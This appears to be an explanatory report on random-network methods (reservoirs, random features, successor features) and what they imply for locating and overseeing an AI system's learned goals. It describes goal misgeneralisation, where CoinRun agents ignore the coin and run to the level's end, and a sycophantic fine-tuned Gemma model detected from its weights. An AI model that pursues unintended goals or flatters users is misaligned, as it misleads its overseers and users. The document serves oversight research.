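# What Reservoir Computing and Random Feature Models Reveal About Where Learned Goals Reside

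## Random networks with a trained readout

Reservoir computing and random feature models are machine learning methods that set most of a neural network's connection strengths at random and never change them. Training adjusts only the last step, which combines the network's internal signals into an output. The approach is about as old as neural networks. According to *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), the bottom layer of the earliest networks consisted of randomly connected "associator units". The approach came back in the 2000s. In *Harnessing nonlinearity*, Jaeger and Haas (2004) predicted a chaotic signal (one that follows exact rules but is hard to forecast because small errors grow quickly) and improved on the accuracy of earlier techniques by a factor of 2400.

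These networks start out random, and training makes them useful while leaving nearly all of their weights unchanged. It is natural to conclude that whatever a network learned sits in the few weights that training changed. One argument about overseeing AI systems extends this to goals. It holds that if the untrained part supplies the ability, then whatever a system has learned to pursue must lie in the small trained part, so anyone checking its goals could concentrate on that part and mostly ignore the rest. It is far from obvious that this holds for large modern systems, but in the small models one can work out exactly what each part contributes.

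### The parts of a network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights (the strengths of its connections), adds the results and a constant called its bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Common choices for this function are ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The unit's output is called its activation. Activations vary with the network's input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

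A network's last layer, the readout, computes the output from the network's internal activity, usually as a weighted sum. The numbers it takes as input are called features. Weights are frozen if they keep their starting values during training. If all the weights before the readout are frozen, training can change only how much each feature contributes to the output. In ordinary deep learning, no weights are frozen, so training also changes the features themselves, which researchers call feature learning.

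Today's large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its embedding turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of blocks then transforms these lists. In each block, attention carries information between positions in the text. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of the kind just described, then processes each position separately. The transformer's readout is the unembedding, a single matrix that converts the final list into a score for every token that might come next.

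Developers usually train a transformer language model in stages. Pretraining adjusts all the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. When people compare a language model to a random network with a trained readout, the pretrained model stands in for the random network, and whatever fine-tuning changed stands in for the readout. This comparison is looser than it looks, because pretraining has already heavily shaped the features that are supposed to be random.

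### Fitting only the readout

The simplest of the random models to describe is the extreme learning machine, which Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006), in *Extreme learning machine*, laid out in three steps. Draw the weights and biases of one hidden layer at random. Run the training inputs through that layer and record the features. Then solve for the readout weights that bring the outputs as close as possible to the targets, measured in squared error. That last step is a textbook problem in linear algebra and needs no gradual adjustment, so it takes a small fraction of the time of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues also proved that, with a smooth activation function and as many hidden units as distinct training examples, the fit is exact with probability one. (Wang and Wan (2008), in *Comments on “The Extreme Learning Machine”*, objected that the idea needed no new name, since Broomhead and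 Lowe, and Pao and colleagues, had proposed it earlier.)

An exact fit isn't always welcome, since it reproduces the noise in the training data along with the pattern. A gentler method is ridge regression, which Lukoševičius (2012), in *A Practical Guide to Applying Echo State Networks*, recommends as the first choice for echo state networks, a type of random network with memory. Put the features for every training example side by side as the columns of a matrix X, with a row of ones to supply the bias, and put the targets in a matrix Y in the same order. The readout weights are then

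W_out = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + βI)⁻¹

Here Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and β is a positive number that the designer picks by testing on data held back from training. These weights minimise the squared error plus β times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty discourages very large readout weights, which Lukoševičius points out amplify tiny differences among the features and make the output very sensitive to slight departures from the training conditions.

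The targets Y appear in this formula only once, as a factor, so replacing Y with −Y changes the solution from W_out to −W_out, whatever the features and β. Two networks with opposite tasks can therefore share every frozen weight and differ only in the sign of their readouts. Separate outputs also don't interfere, because each row of W_out depends on only the corresponding row of Y. Lukoševičius and Jaeger (2009), in *Reservoir Computing Approaches to Recurrent Neural Network Training*, count this as a practical advantage because an engineer can add a new task by attaching a new output unit to the same random network without disrupting the older outputs.

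Adjusting only a random network's biases, or only the prompt given to a transformer, can also produce a very wide range of functions. But the mathematics is easiest for the readout, and most of the theory concerns it.

### Random features and kernels

Rahimi and Recht arrived at much the same design in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) while trying to speed up kernel machines, a family of methods that includes the support vector machine. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are. To predict the answer for a new input, a kernel machine compares it with stored training examples and takes a weighted sum in which the most similar examples count most.

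A kernel machine is equivalent to a readout on fixed features, because every valid kernel is an inner product. Each input has a list of features, and the similarity between two inputs is found by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The lists may be infinitely long, so kernel machines avoid writing them out and work with the similarities between pairs of examples. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, and with half a million examples, training could take days on the workstations of the time.

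Rahimi and Recht replace the kernel's full list of features with a short random one. For the Gaussian kernel, under which similarity falls off with distance along a bell curve, they draw a random vector ω from a bell-shaped distribution and use cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) as two features of the input x. For a pair of inputs x and y, the inner product of these features is cos(ω·(x − y)), and its average over all possible draws of ω is exactly the kernel. With D draws, the chance that the sample average differs from the kernel by ε or more, for a given pair, is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2). For a thousand draws and an error of 0.1, this is less than 1.4 percent. Ridge regression on these features then gives nearly the same predictions as the kernel machine.

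On Adult, a classification benchmark with 32,000 training records, random cosine and sine features gave an error of 14.9 percent after 9 seconds of computing, while an exact support vector machine got 15.1 percent in 7 minutes. On Forest Cover, a benchmark with 522,000 records, the same type of feature gave 11.6 percent error even with D at 5,000, against 2.2 percent for the exact machine. Rahimi and Recht then tried random features that lay randomly shifted grids over the input space and record the cell each input falls into, and the error dropped to 2.2 percent. Both readouts were trained by ridge regression, so the drop from 11.6 to 2.2 percent came from the choice of random features.

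That result means the random part of the model isn't blank, because whoever picks the distribution of the random weights also picks a notion of similarity before the model has seen any data. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* opens with an old story about two AI pioneers, Gerald Sussman and Marvin Minsky. Sussman, then a novice, tells Minsky that he has wired a neural network at random so that it will have no preconceptions about how to play tic-tac-toe. Minsky shuts his eyes. When Sussman asks why, Minsky says he is doing it so that the room will be empty. The story is usually taken to mean that a randomly wired network still has preconceptions, but its builder doesn't know what they are.

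The paper drops the kernel and allows any bounded features with parameters drawn from any distribution, so little besides their histories separates random features from extreme learning machines. With m training examples and K random features, the expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable by a margin that shrinks like 1/√m + 1/√K. Here "best achievable" covers only functions that put no great weight on features the chosen distribution rarely produces, so the guarantee still depends on the preconceptions built into that distribution.

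### Reservoirs and fading memory

Extreme learning machines and random features treat each input on its own. A reservoir adds memory. It is a fixed recurrent network, meaning that its units feed back into one another, and its changing state serves as a set of features of the recent input. Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, introduced the version known as the echo state network. Apart from a difference in how one numbers the time steps, its basic update is

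x(t+1) = tanh(W x(t) + W_in u(t))

where u(t) is the input at time t, x(t) is the list of the reservoir's activations, and the matrices W and W_in are random and frozen. A readout y(t) = W_out x(t) produces the output. To fit it, the designer feeds in the training signal, records the states as the columns of X, and solves the same regression as before.

In his first demonstration, Jaeger built a network of 100 units, giving each possible internal connection a 5 percent chance of existing, with a strength of 0.4 or −0.4. He fed the network a sine wave. The target, which played no part in choosing the wiring, was half the seventh power of that wave. He ran the network for 300 steps, discarded the first 100, and fitted 100 output weights to the rest. On test data the mean squared error was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the output typically missed by less than a ten-millionth, on a target that swings between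 −0.5 and 0.5. Each unit had responded to the sine wave with a distorted wave of the same period, and the distortions differed from unit to unit because the wiring was irregular. The regression found a weighted sum of these waves that closely matched the target.

Jaeger discarded the early steps because they still depended on the network's starting state, and a reservoir is only useful if that dependence dies out. For example, the dependence persists in a single unit with no input and a feedback weight of 2, which follows x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)). The unit settles at about 0.96 if it starts slightly above zero and at about −0.96 if it starts slightly below. The input history is the same in both cases, so any readout that uses the unit will give different outputs for the same input, depending on where the unit started. Weights fitted on one run would be useless on another. Jaeger therefore requires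 the echo state property, under which the input history alone determines the current state.

Older inputs also have to fade. Lukoševičius notes that a reservoir cannot store more independent past values than it has units, so old inputs that kept their full influence would crowd out the recent ones that most tasks depend on. Formally, a reservoir has fading memory if, for any desired precision, there is a finite stretch of recent input such that two signals that nearly agree over that stretch produce outputs that agree to that precision, whatever happened earlier. A plain reservoir therefore cannot store a fact indefinitely.

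Designers control the rate of fading mainly by scaling W. Its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, roughly measures how strongly activity sustains itself from one step to the next. Lukoševičius suggests 1 as a reference point, with higher values for tasks that need a longer memory. He lists the spectral radius, the strength of the input weights and the speed at which the units respond as three settings that matter a great deal and differ from task to task. He advises choosing them by training a readout and measuring its error. The designer therefore builds some information about the task into the reservoir, although no training algorithm adjusts its individual weights. A few numbers could hardly encode anything as detailed as a plan, but even in this cleanest case, it is slightly too strong to claim that the frozen reservoir is independent of the task.

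Wolfgang Maass and his colleagues independently developed the same idea as a model of brain tissue. *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States* (Maass, Natschläger and Markram, 2002) compares a circuit of neurons to a liquid disturbed by falling pebbles. At any moment the ripples carry information about the recent pebbles, though the liquid was never built to record them. Researchers have since used a bucket of water as a reservoir. The paper's liquid state machine replaces tanh units with simulated neurons that communicate by brief electrical spikes. Each readout is specific to its task, but the circuit need not be, and many readouts can use the same circuit at once.

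Maass and colleagues also prove that such machines can approximate any computation with fading memory, given two conditions. The separation property requires inputs that differ in relevant ways to drive the circuit into different states. The approximation property requires a readout flexible enough to turn those states into the desired outputs. The readout assigns meaning to the circuit's states, but it cannot distinguish two inputs that drive the circuit into the same state.

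One common variant spoils this tidy picture. Jaeger allows the output to feed back into the reservoir through another fixed matrix, W_back, which lets a network generate a rhythm or hold a switch in position. With a linear readout and feedback from the previous output, W_back y(t) equals W_back W_out x(t), and the update becomes

x(t+1) = tanh((W + W_back W_out) x(t) + W_in u(t))

The trained weights are now part of the feedback loop. W is unchanged, but the reservoir behaves as if it had been altered, and its features depend on what the readout learned. A language model writing a long answer is in a similar position, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

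### An example with two units

A network small enough to check by hand shows what a readout can and can't determine. The inputs are pairs (x₁, x₂) in which each number is +1 or −1. Two frozen units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and a readout takes a weighted sum of their activations and adds a bias. A positive output means yes and a negative one means no.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | Readout (1, 1), bias −1 | Readout (−1, −1), bias +1 |
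|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

With readout weights (1, 1) and bias −1, the network outputs yes exactly when the two numbers are equal. With weights (−1, −1) and bias +1, it outputs yes exactly when they are unequal. The frozen units are identical in both networks, so someone who inspected only those units could not tell which network they came from.

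The units are still necessary, because a readout attached directly to x₁ and x₂ could not detect equality. Its outputs for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) always add up to twice its bias, because the weights' contributions cancel, and the same is true of its outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Detecting equality requires a positive sum for one pair and a negative sum for the other, but the two sums are always equal. In this sense, the frozen units provide the ability while the trained readout sets the direction, as assumed in the argument about oversight.

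The same network cannot report x₁ with any readout. The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give the features (0, 0), so the output for both is the bias, but x₁ differs between them. There are sixteen ways to assign yes or no to four inputs, and a readout on these two units can produce the eight that treat (1, −1) and (−1, 1) alike. The readout determines which of those eight the network computes. The frozen units rule out the other eight, however the readout is trained. It would also be hard to tell what the network computes from the readout weights alone, since the weights (1, 1) represent "equal" only in combination with these particular units.

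Adding a third frozen unit, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), makes all sixteen assignments available, because it outputs 2 for (1, −1) and 0 for the other three inputs. For example, a readout with weights (1, 0, 1) and bias −1 outputs x₁. Wide random layers can do the same for larger sets of points. *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski, 2026) considers m data points, where the directions of any two are at least an angle θ away from being the same or opposite. It proves that on the order of m/θ random units are enough, with high probability, for the readout alone to fit any labels.

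With a layer that wide, the readout can fit any labelling of the known points, but the random features make some labellings easier to fit than others. Some need only small readout weights, while others need very large ones, which ridge regression penalises. Fitting labels on known points is also much easier than predicting them for new inputs. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) finds that even the best random feature model does worse on new inputs than an optimally trained network that can learn its own features.

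## What it means for a goal to reside in part of a network

The argument about oversight treats a system's goal and its ability to achieve that goal as separate things, which could be in different parts of a network. A goal here means whatever the system's behaviour is directed at across many situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists goal-directedness, intelligence and the range of available actions as separate factors in how much of an agent an AI is. A missing goal is often hard to tell from a missing ability, because a system that lacks either one will fail. The video game CoinRun provides a fairly clear case in which a system kept its ability but turned out to have the wrong goal.

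### The CoinRun agents

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to play it on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved the coin to random places, the trained agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

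This is called goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. An agent that ran into the first enemy would show a failure of capability instead. To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent is trying to reach some goal, and the second is that it is following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and the first explanation makes the path more probable than the second does. In tests on simulated paths in a grid, the probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened to meet a memorised route.

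Counting coins alone would have been misleading, since an agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The paper suggests that the small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agents' goal depended heavily on the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of them, the agents became much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agents then pursued it wherever it was.

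High scores in training are weak evidence that an agent has the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a simple version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose the total reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and some other goal call for different behaviour in only a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the other goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best possible score, so if α is no larger than ε, it can stop at an agent with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced but didn't eliminate the problem in grid worlds by steering training towards levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score. Not every developer can find such levels,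 so being able to look for the goal inside the network would be very useful.

Locating a goal in part of a network presupposes that the agent has a goal stable enough to find, and simple agents seem to. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then gave each agent pairs of objects to choose between. In most of these pairs, training had not rewarded one choice over the other. They used some of the pairs to fit a single score for each object, separately for each agent. In 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

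### Stored, readable and controlling

Saying that a goal resides in part of a network can mean at least three things. The goal is stored in a part if training put it there. It is readable in a part if an observer can decode it from that part's weights or activations. A part controls the goal if changing that part changes what the system pursues but leaves its ability intact.

A toy robot shows how these meanings can differ. The robot stands in a corridor between a red door and a blue door. Its input r is 1 when the red door is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. A frozen unit multiplies r by a random weight g, which happens to be 1. A trained readout multiplies the result by w, and the robot goes right if w·g·r is positive and left if it is negative. Training rewards the robot for reaching the red door, which sets w to 1. A separate trained output predicts the colour of the door the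 robot will reach and shows it on a display. This output learns to show "red".

The weight w stores the goal and also controls it, since changing w to −1 sends the robot to the blue door just as reliably. But nobody could read the goal from w alone, because w = 1 would mean "blue" if g had been −1. The frozen weight g also controls the goal, since flipping its sign redirects the robot in the same way, even though training never changed g and so stored nothing in it. The display is the easiest place to read the goal, and training put the information there, but rewiring the display would not change where the robot goes.

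The CoinRun agents had something like this display. Langosco and colleagues trained networks with two sets of output layers on a shared body. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. These estimates guide the actor's training. They were much higher near the end of a level and peaked when the character was touching the end wall, while a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's apparent goal, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Inferring the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have given the wrong answer, and editing the critic's output layers after training wouldn't have changed the agent's moves.

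### The argument in numbered premises

The argument for concentrating oversight on the trained part of a network runs as follows.

1. The untrained part of the network supplies much of its capability.
2. Everything the network has learned is in the trained part.
3. Goals are learned.
4. The trained part is small, known and near the output.
5. Large trained networks are enough like this for the same reasoning to apply to them.

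So oversight of a network's goals can concentrate on the trained part.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that the trained part stores the goal, but the conclusion requires more, because an overseer wants to read or change the goal. Premise 4 makes the trained part easier to search, but even a small part can be unreadable, as the robot's single weight w was. Premise 1 matters mostly for control, because if the trained part also supplied the capability, changing it to correct a goal could easily damage the capability.

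CoinRun supports premise 3, but training doesn't fully determine a goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. In both experiments the reward was equally compatible with following colour or shape, so something else must have determined which one the agents followed, such as the design of the network or the details of the images.

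Brown and Young also found a result that complicates premise 5. They trained 96 of their agents in two stages, with a goal object for each stage, and preferences for the first object's features persisted after the second stage. Large language models are also trained in several stages. If an overseer counts only what the latest stage changed as "the trained part", some of the model's goals may come from earlier stages and lie outside that part.

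The remaining sections test these premises against theory and experiments. Premise 2 needs only a little arithmetic, so it comes first.

### A readout without its features

The two-unit network described earlier computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) from a pair of inputs that are each +1 or −1. With readout weights (1, 1) and bias −1, it outputs yes exactly when the inputs are equal. Replacing the frozen units with ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) makes the same readout detect inequality instead. For the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both units output 0, so the readout gives −1, which means no. For (1, −1) and (−1, 1), one unit outputs 2 and the other 0, so the readout gives 1, which means yes.

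The same thing happens with larger networks. A readout fitted to one random reservoir has no particular meaning on another, because its hundredth weight multiplies the hundredth unit, and the hundredth units of the two reservoirs are unrelated. The readout weights depend on the reservoir because ridge regression computes them from both the frozen features X and the targets Y.

Premise 2 is therefore true only as a claim about where training made its changes, since the trained part doesn't carry the learned content by itself. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because an overseer can still concentrate on the readout as long as the frozen part is available to interpret it. That is easy in reservoir computing, where the designer has the frozen weights and can run any input through them. But with a language model, the corresponding frozen part would be a huge pretrained network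 that nobody fully understands.

### Looking for goals in raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make the much broader objection that goals have no definite location inside a network and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively at all. Part of their case is that goals are vague. An agent that wins tennis matches might have the goal of winning, winning by some margin, or winning within a certain time, and it is hard to say in general what would decide between these. They also argue that a goal can depend on the world outside the agent. A mouse may search for cheese while keeping track only of something yellow, so nothing inside the mouse fully represents the cheese.

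Their third point, multiple realisability, bears most directly on the argument about oversight. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different internal mechanisms, and a single system may contain several mechanisms that serve the same goal. If so, there may be no common internal pattern for an overseer to look for.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested this by training up to 1,000 small feed-forward networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Each task used a different pair of Gaussian distributions (bell-shaped clouds of data points), with different means and variances. A straight boundary could separate the two classes in either task, which guaranteed that training would succeed. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. A probe is a small classifier trained to decode some fact from a network's weights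 or activations. Both kinds did no better than chance on held-out networks once there were enough networks for the results to be statistically meaningful. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable in this way.

The experiment shows less than that. A network's weights completely determine what it computes, so running it on examples from both tasks and checking which task's examples it classifies correctly would reveal which task it learned, unless the same boundary works for both. The information was almost certainly in the weights, and the probes failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes' biases could explain the failure, but they consider this less likely because linear and nonlinear probes both failed.

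Both kinds of probe faced the same obstacle, however, because they received the weights as raw numbers. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways. Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025) note in *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields* that because of symmetries like this, networks that behave identically can have weights that are arbitrarily far apart. If Rajcic and Søgaard's networks were linear throughout, as their description suggests, the obstacle is easy to remove by multiplying the matrices of successive layers together, which gives a single set of weights that doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units.

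Other researchers have had more success with raw weights. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) studied 16,000 trained networks and found that even a short run of consecutive weights could reveal a great deal about how a network was trained. In *MLDS* (2021), standard classifiers were 87 to 100 percent accurate at identifying which of five sources a network's training data came from. With 100 sources, the best classifier reached 46 percent, compared with 1 percent for guessing.

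The closest comparison comes from *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research* (Kurtenbach and Shamir, 2025). They trained 10,000 image classifiers of identical design, a thousand for each of ten kinds of object, such as churches, golf balls and French horns. Each network had 91,481 weights and learned to recognise one kind of object among pictures of the others. They then tested whether several methods could identify from the weights which object a network recognised. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

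| Method applied to the raw weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 72% |
| XGBoost | 69% |
| Random forest | 49% |
| Support vector machine | 25% |
| Deep neural network | 19% |
| Logistic regression | 10% |

Someone who had tried only logistic regression would have concluded that the weights held no trace of the task. Kurtenbach and Shamir attribute the success of naive Bayes to its assumption that each weight is independent of the others. It may also matter that naive Bayes, in its usual form for numerical data, uses the spread of each weight as well as its average, while logistic regression bases its decision on a weighted sum. If the tasks differ mainly in how widely certain weights vary, a weighted sum could easily miss it. (Kurtenbach and Shamir don't report whether their networks began training from the same random weights, which would make the trained weights easier to compare.)

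Language models can now read small networks' weights as text, with mixed results. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four networks that each played a different Atari game, without running the networks or listing the possible games. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, and in 6 of 8 after Kundu had reordered the hidden units. It looked for the bytes of the console's memory that a network relied on most. For Pong and Breakout, it then recalled what those bytes represent. It could not recall this for Ms. Pac-Man and got that game wrong every time.

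Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this kind of success. Given a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, Claude correctly found that the output weights separate vehicles from animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still found the two groups, but every interpretation it gave of a pair of classes was wrong because it had relied on the dataset's usual order. Claude also guessed CIFAR-10, with less confidence, when Ahmed scrambled the weights so thoroughly that the network no longer worked. A correct answer about what a network learned can therefore come largely from the interpreter's background knowledge. In this experiment, Claude could identify the two groups from the weights, but not what they represented.

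### Why shared features make weights comparable

Multiple realisability is a much smaller problem when networks share their frozen features. The derivation below is this report's own, not a published reply to Rajcic and Søgaard.

Take many networks with the same frozen features and fit each readout by ridge regression. For a single output, write the readout weights as a row vector w and the targets as a row vector y. With the feature matrix X and the positive penalty β as before, ridge regression minimises

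L(w) = ‖y − wX‖² + β‖w‖²

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

w(X Xᵀ + βI) = y Xᵀ

For any nonzero row vector v,

v(X Xᵀ + βI)vᵀ = ‖vX‖² + β‖v‖² > 0

The matrix in brackets therefore has an inverse, and exactly one w solves the equation. So for fixed features, training inputs and β, each set of targets has a single readout. Without the penalty, a network with more features than training examples would have infinitely many readouts that fit equally well.

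Now compare two tasks, A and B, with the same training inputs but different targets:

w_A − w_B = (y_A − y_B) Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + βI)⁻¹

The two tasks produce the same weights only if (y_A − y_B)Xᵀ is zero, meaning that the difference between their targets is orthogonal to every feature. If each network is trained on its own random sample of data, its weights will vary around a typical value for its task, and they will vary less as the samples grow. A linear probe can then tell the tasks apart if their typical values differ by enough.

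The situation is different if each network draws its own random features. Suppose the hidden units use tanh and their incoming weights and biases come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. Reversing the signs of one unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its activation, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Ridge regression then reverses the sign of that unit's readout weight, so the network computes the same function. Both versions of the unit are equally likely to be drawn, so each readout weight averages exactly zero over draws, whatever the task. A linear probe trained only on the readout weights therefore has no difference in averages to use. In this setting, Rajcic and Søgaard's negative result is roughly what we should expect, and an overseer would need to examine the features as well.

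Overseers of language models will often be in the more favourable position, because developers fine-tune many versions of one pretrained model and can compare each version's weights with that shared starting point. Kundu's study includes a small example with three pairs of fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. Each pair had one honest version and one sycophantic version, which tells users what they want to hear. Claude could consult the vocabulary and the frozen embedding that all the versions shared, and it picked out the sycophantic version from the weights in all six attempts. Guessing would get all six right about once in 64 tries, so this evidence is encouraging but limited. Fine-tuning also changes weights in many layers at once, which the proof of uniqueness doesn't cover.

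Even where the proof applies, no inspection of the weights could reveal which goal the trainer had in mind for a CoinRun agent if the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. In those levels, an expert player who wants the coin and one who wants to reach the end make the same moves, so y_A equals y_B, and readouts fitted to copy those moves are identical. At best, inspection could reveal what the agent will do once the coin moves, which depends on how much weight the readout gives to features that track the coin and to features that track the end of the level.

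## Goals expressed as weights on features

The argument for concentrating oversight on the trained part of a network works best for agents whose designers made the goal a list of weights. One such design, successor features, separates predictions about what will happen from weights for how much each outcome matters. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barreto, Dabney and colleagues developed it from a 1993 idea of Peter Dayan's so that an agent could take on a new task in a familiar environment without starting again. They compare the weights to an animal's tastes. Food and water become more or less desirable as the animal gets hungry or thirsty, but its knowledge of where to find them stays the same.

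### Successor features

At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Its policy π is its rule for choosing actions. The value Q^π(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. This total multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

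Suppose the reward at every step is a weighted sum of features of that step, such as how much coffee or food the agent has just picked up:

r(t) = w·φ(t) = w₁φ₁(t) + w₂φ₂(t) + …

Substituting this into the definition of value gives

Q^π(s, a) = E[r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + …]

= E[w·φ(1) + γ w·φ(2) + γ² w·φ(3) + …]

= w·E[φ(1) + γ φ(2) + γ² φ(3) + …]

= w·ψ^π(s, a)

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The weights can move outside the average because they are the same at every step. What remains inside is ψ, the successor features: a list with the expected discounted total of each feature. The value of an action is therefore a readout, with ψ as its features and w as its weights.

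The agent can learn the two parts separately. Successor features obey the equation

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(1) + γ ψ^π(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π selects there. Ordinary values obey the same equation with the reward in place of φ, so any method that learns values from rewards can also learn ψ. To learn w, the agent only has to fit the observed rewards to the features by regression, just as a designer fits the readout of a reservoir.

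For example, suppose the first feature is the number of cups of coffee and the second is the number of meals. An agent has to choose between action A, with ψ = (2, 0.5), and action B, with ψ = (0.5, 2).

| Weights w | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | B |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | −0.5 | B |

The agent's knowledge of what A and B lead to is the same in every row. Only the weights change, and changing them is enough to redirect the agent.

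An overseer can also learn more from reading the weights than from watching the agent. The value of A minus the value of B is 1.5(w₁ − w₂), so someone who sees the agent choose B learns only that w₂ is larger than w₁. An agent that seeks food and an agent that avoids coffee both choose B. If a third action C leads to neither, with ψ = (0, 0), the food-seeker still chooses B, but the coffee-avoider chooses C because 0 is better than −0.5. An overseer with access to w could have predicted this without offering C.

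The same is true of a simplified version of CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Suppose one feature equals 1 when the agent touches the coin, another equals 1 when it touches the end wall, and in training both always happen together for a reward of 10. Any two weights that add up to 10 fit these rewards. Ridge regression with a very light penalty picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 5 and 5. If the wall feature equals 2 instead of 1, the solution is a weight of 2 on the coin and 4 on the wall, so the predicted reward is 2 for the coin alone and 8 for the wall alone. The agent will prefer the wall when the two are separated, only because the wall feature has a larger scale, and anyone who could read the weights could predict this before the coin was moved.

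In a successor-feature agent, the goal thus comes close to residing in the feature weights in every sense of "reside". The weights store the goal if the agent learned them from rewards. They also control the goal, and an overseer who knows what each feature measures can read the goal from them. Knowing what a feature measures is easy for coffee and food but much harder for features that a network has learned on its own.

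### What the weights cannot express

Changing w can only give the agent goals that are weighted sums of the features in φ, a set called the span of φ. Suppose an agent moves around a square room and its only features are its coordinates, x and y. Every reward has the form ax + by, which always reaches its maximum on the edge of the room. No choice of a and b makes the agent head for the centre, even though x and y fully specify its position.

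Well-chosen features can do far better with the same number of weights. Take a ring of n positions, numbered s = 0 to n − 1, with the features cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n). To send the agent to position g, set w to (cos(2πg/n), sin(2πg/n)). By the formula for the cosine of a difference,

w·φ(s) = cos(2π(s − g)/n)

which is largest at s = g. Two weights can therefore specify any of the n destinations. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, use this example and extend it to grids with d dimensions, where 2d features are enough to reach any of the nᵈ positions.

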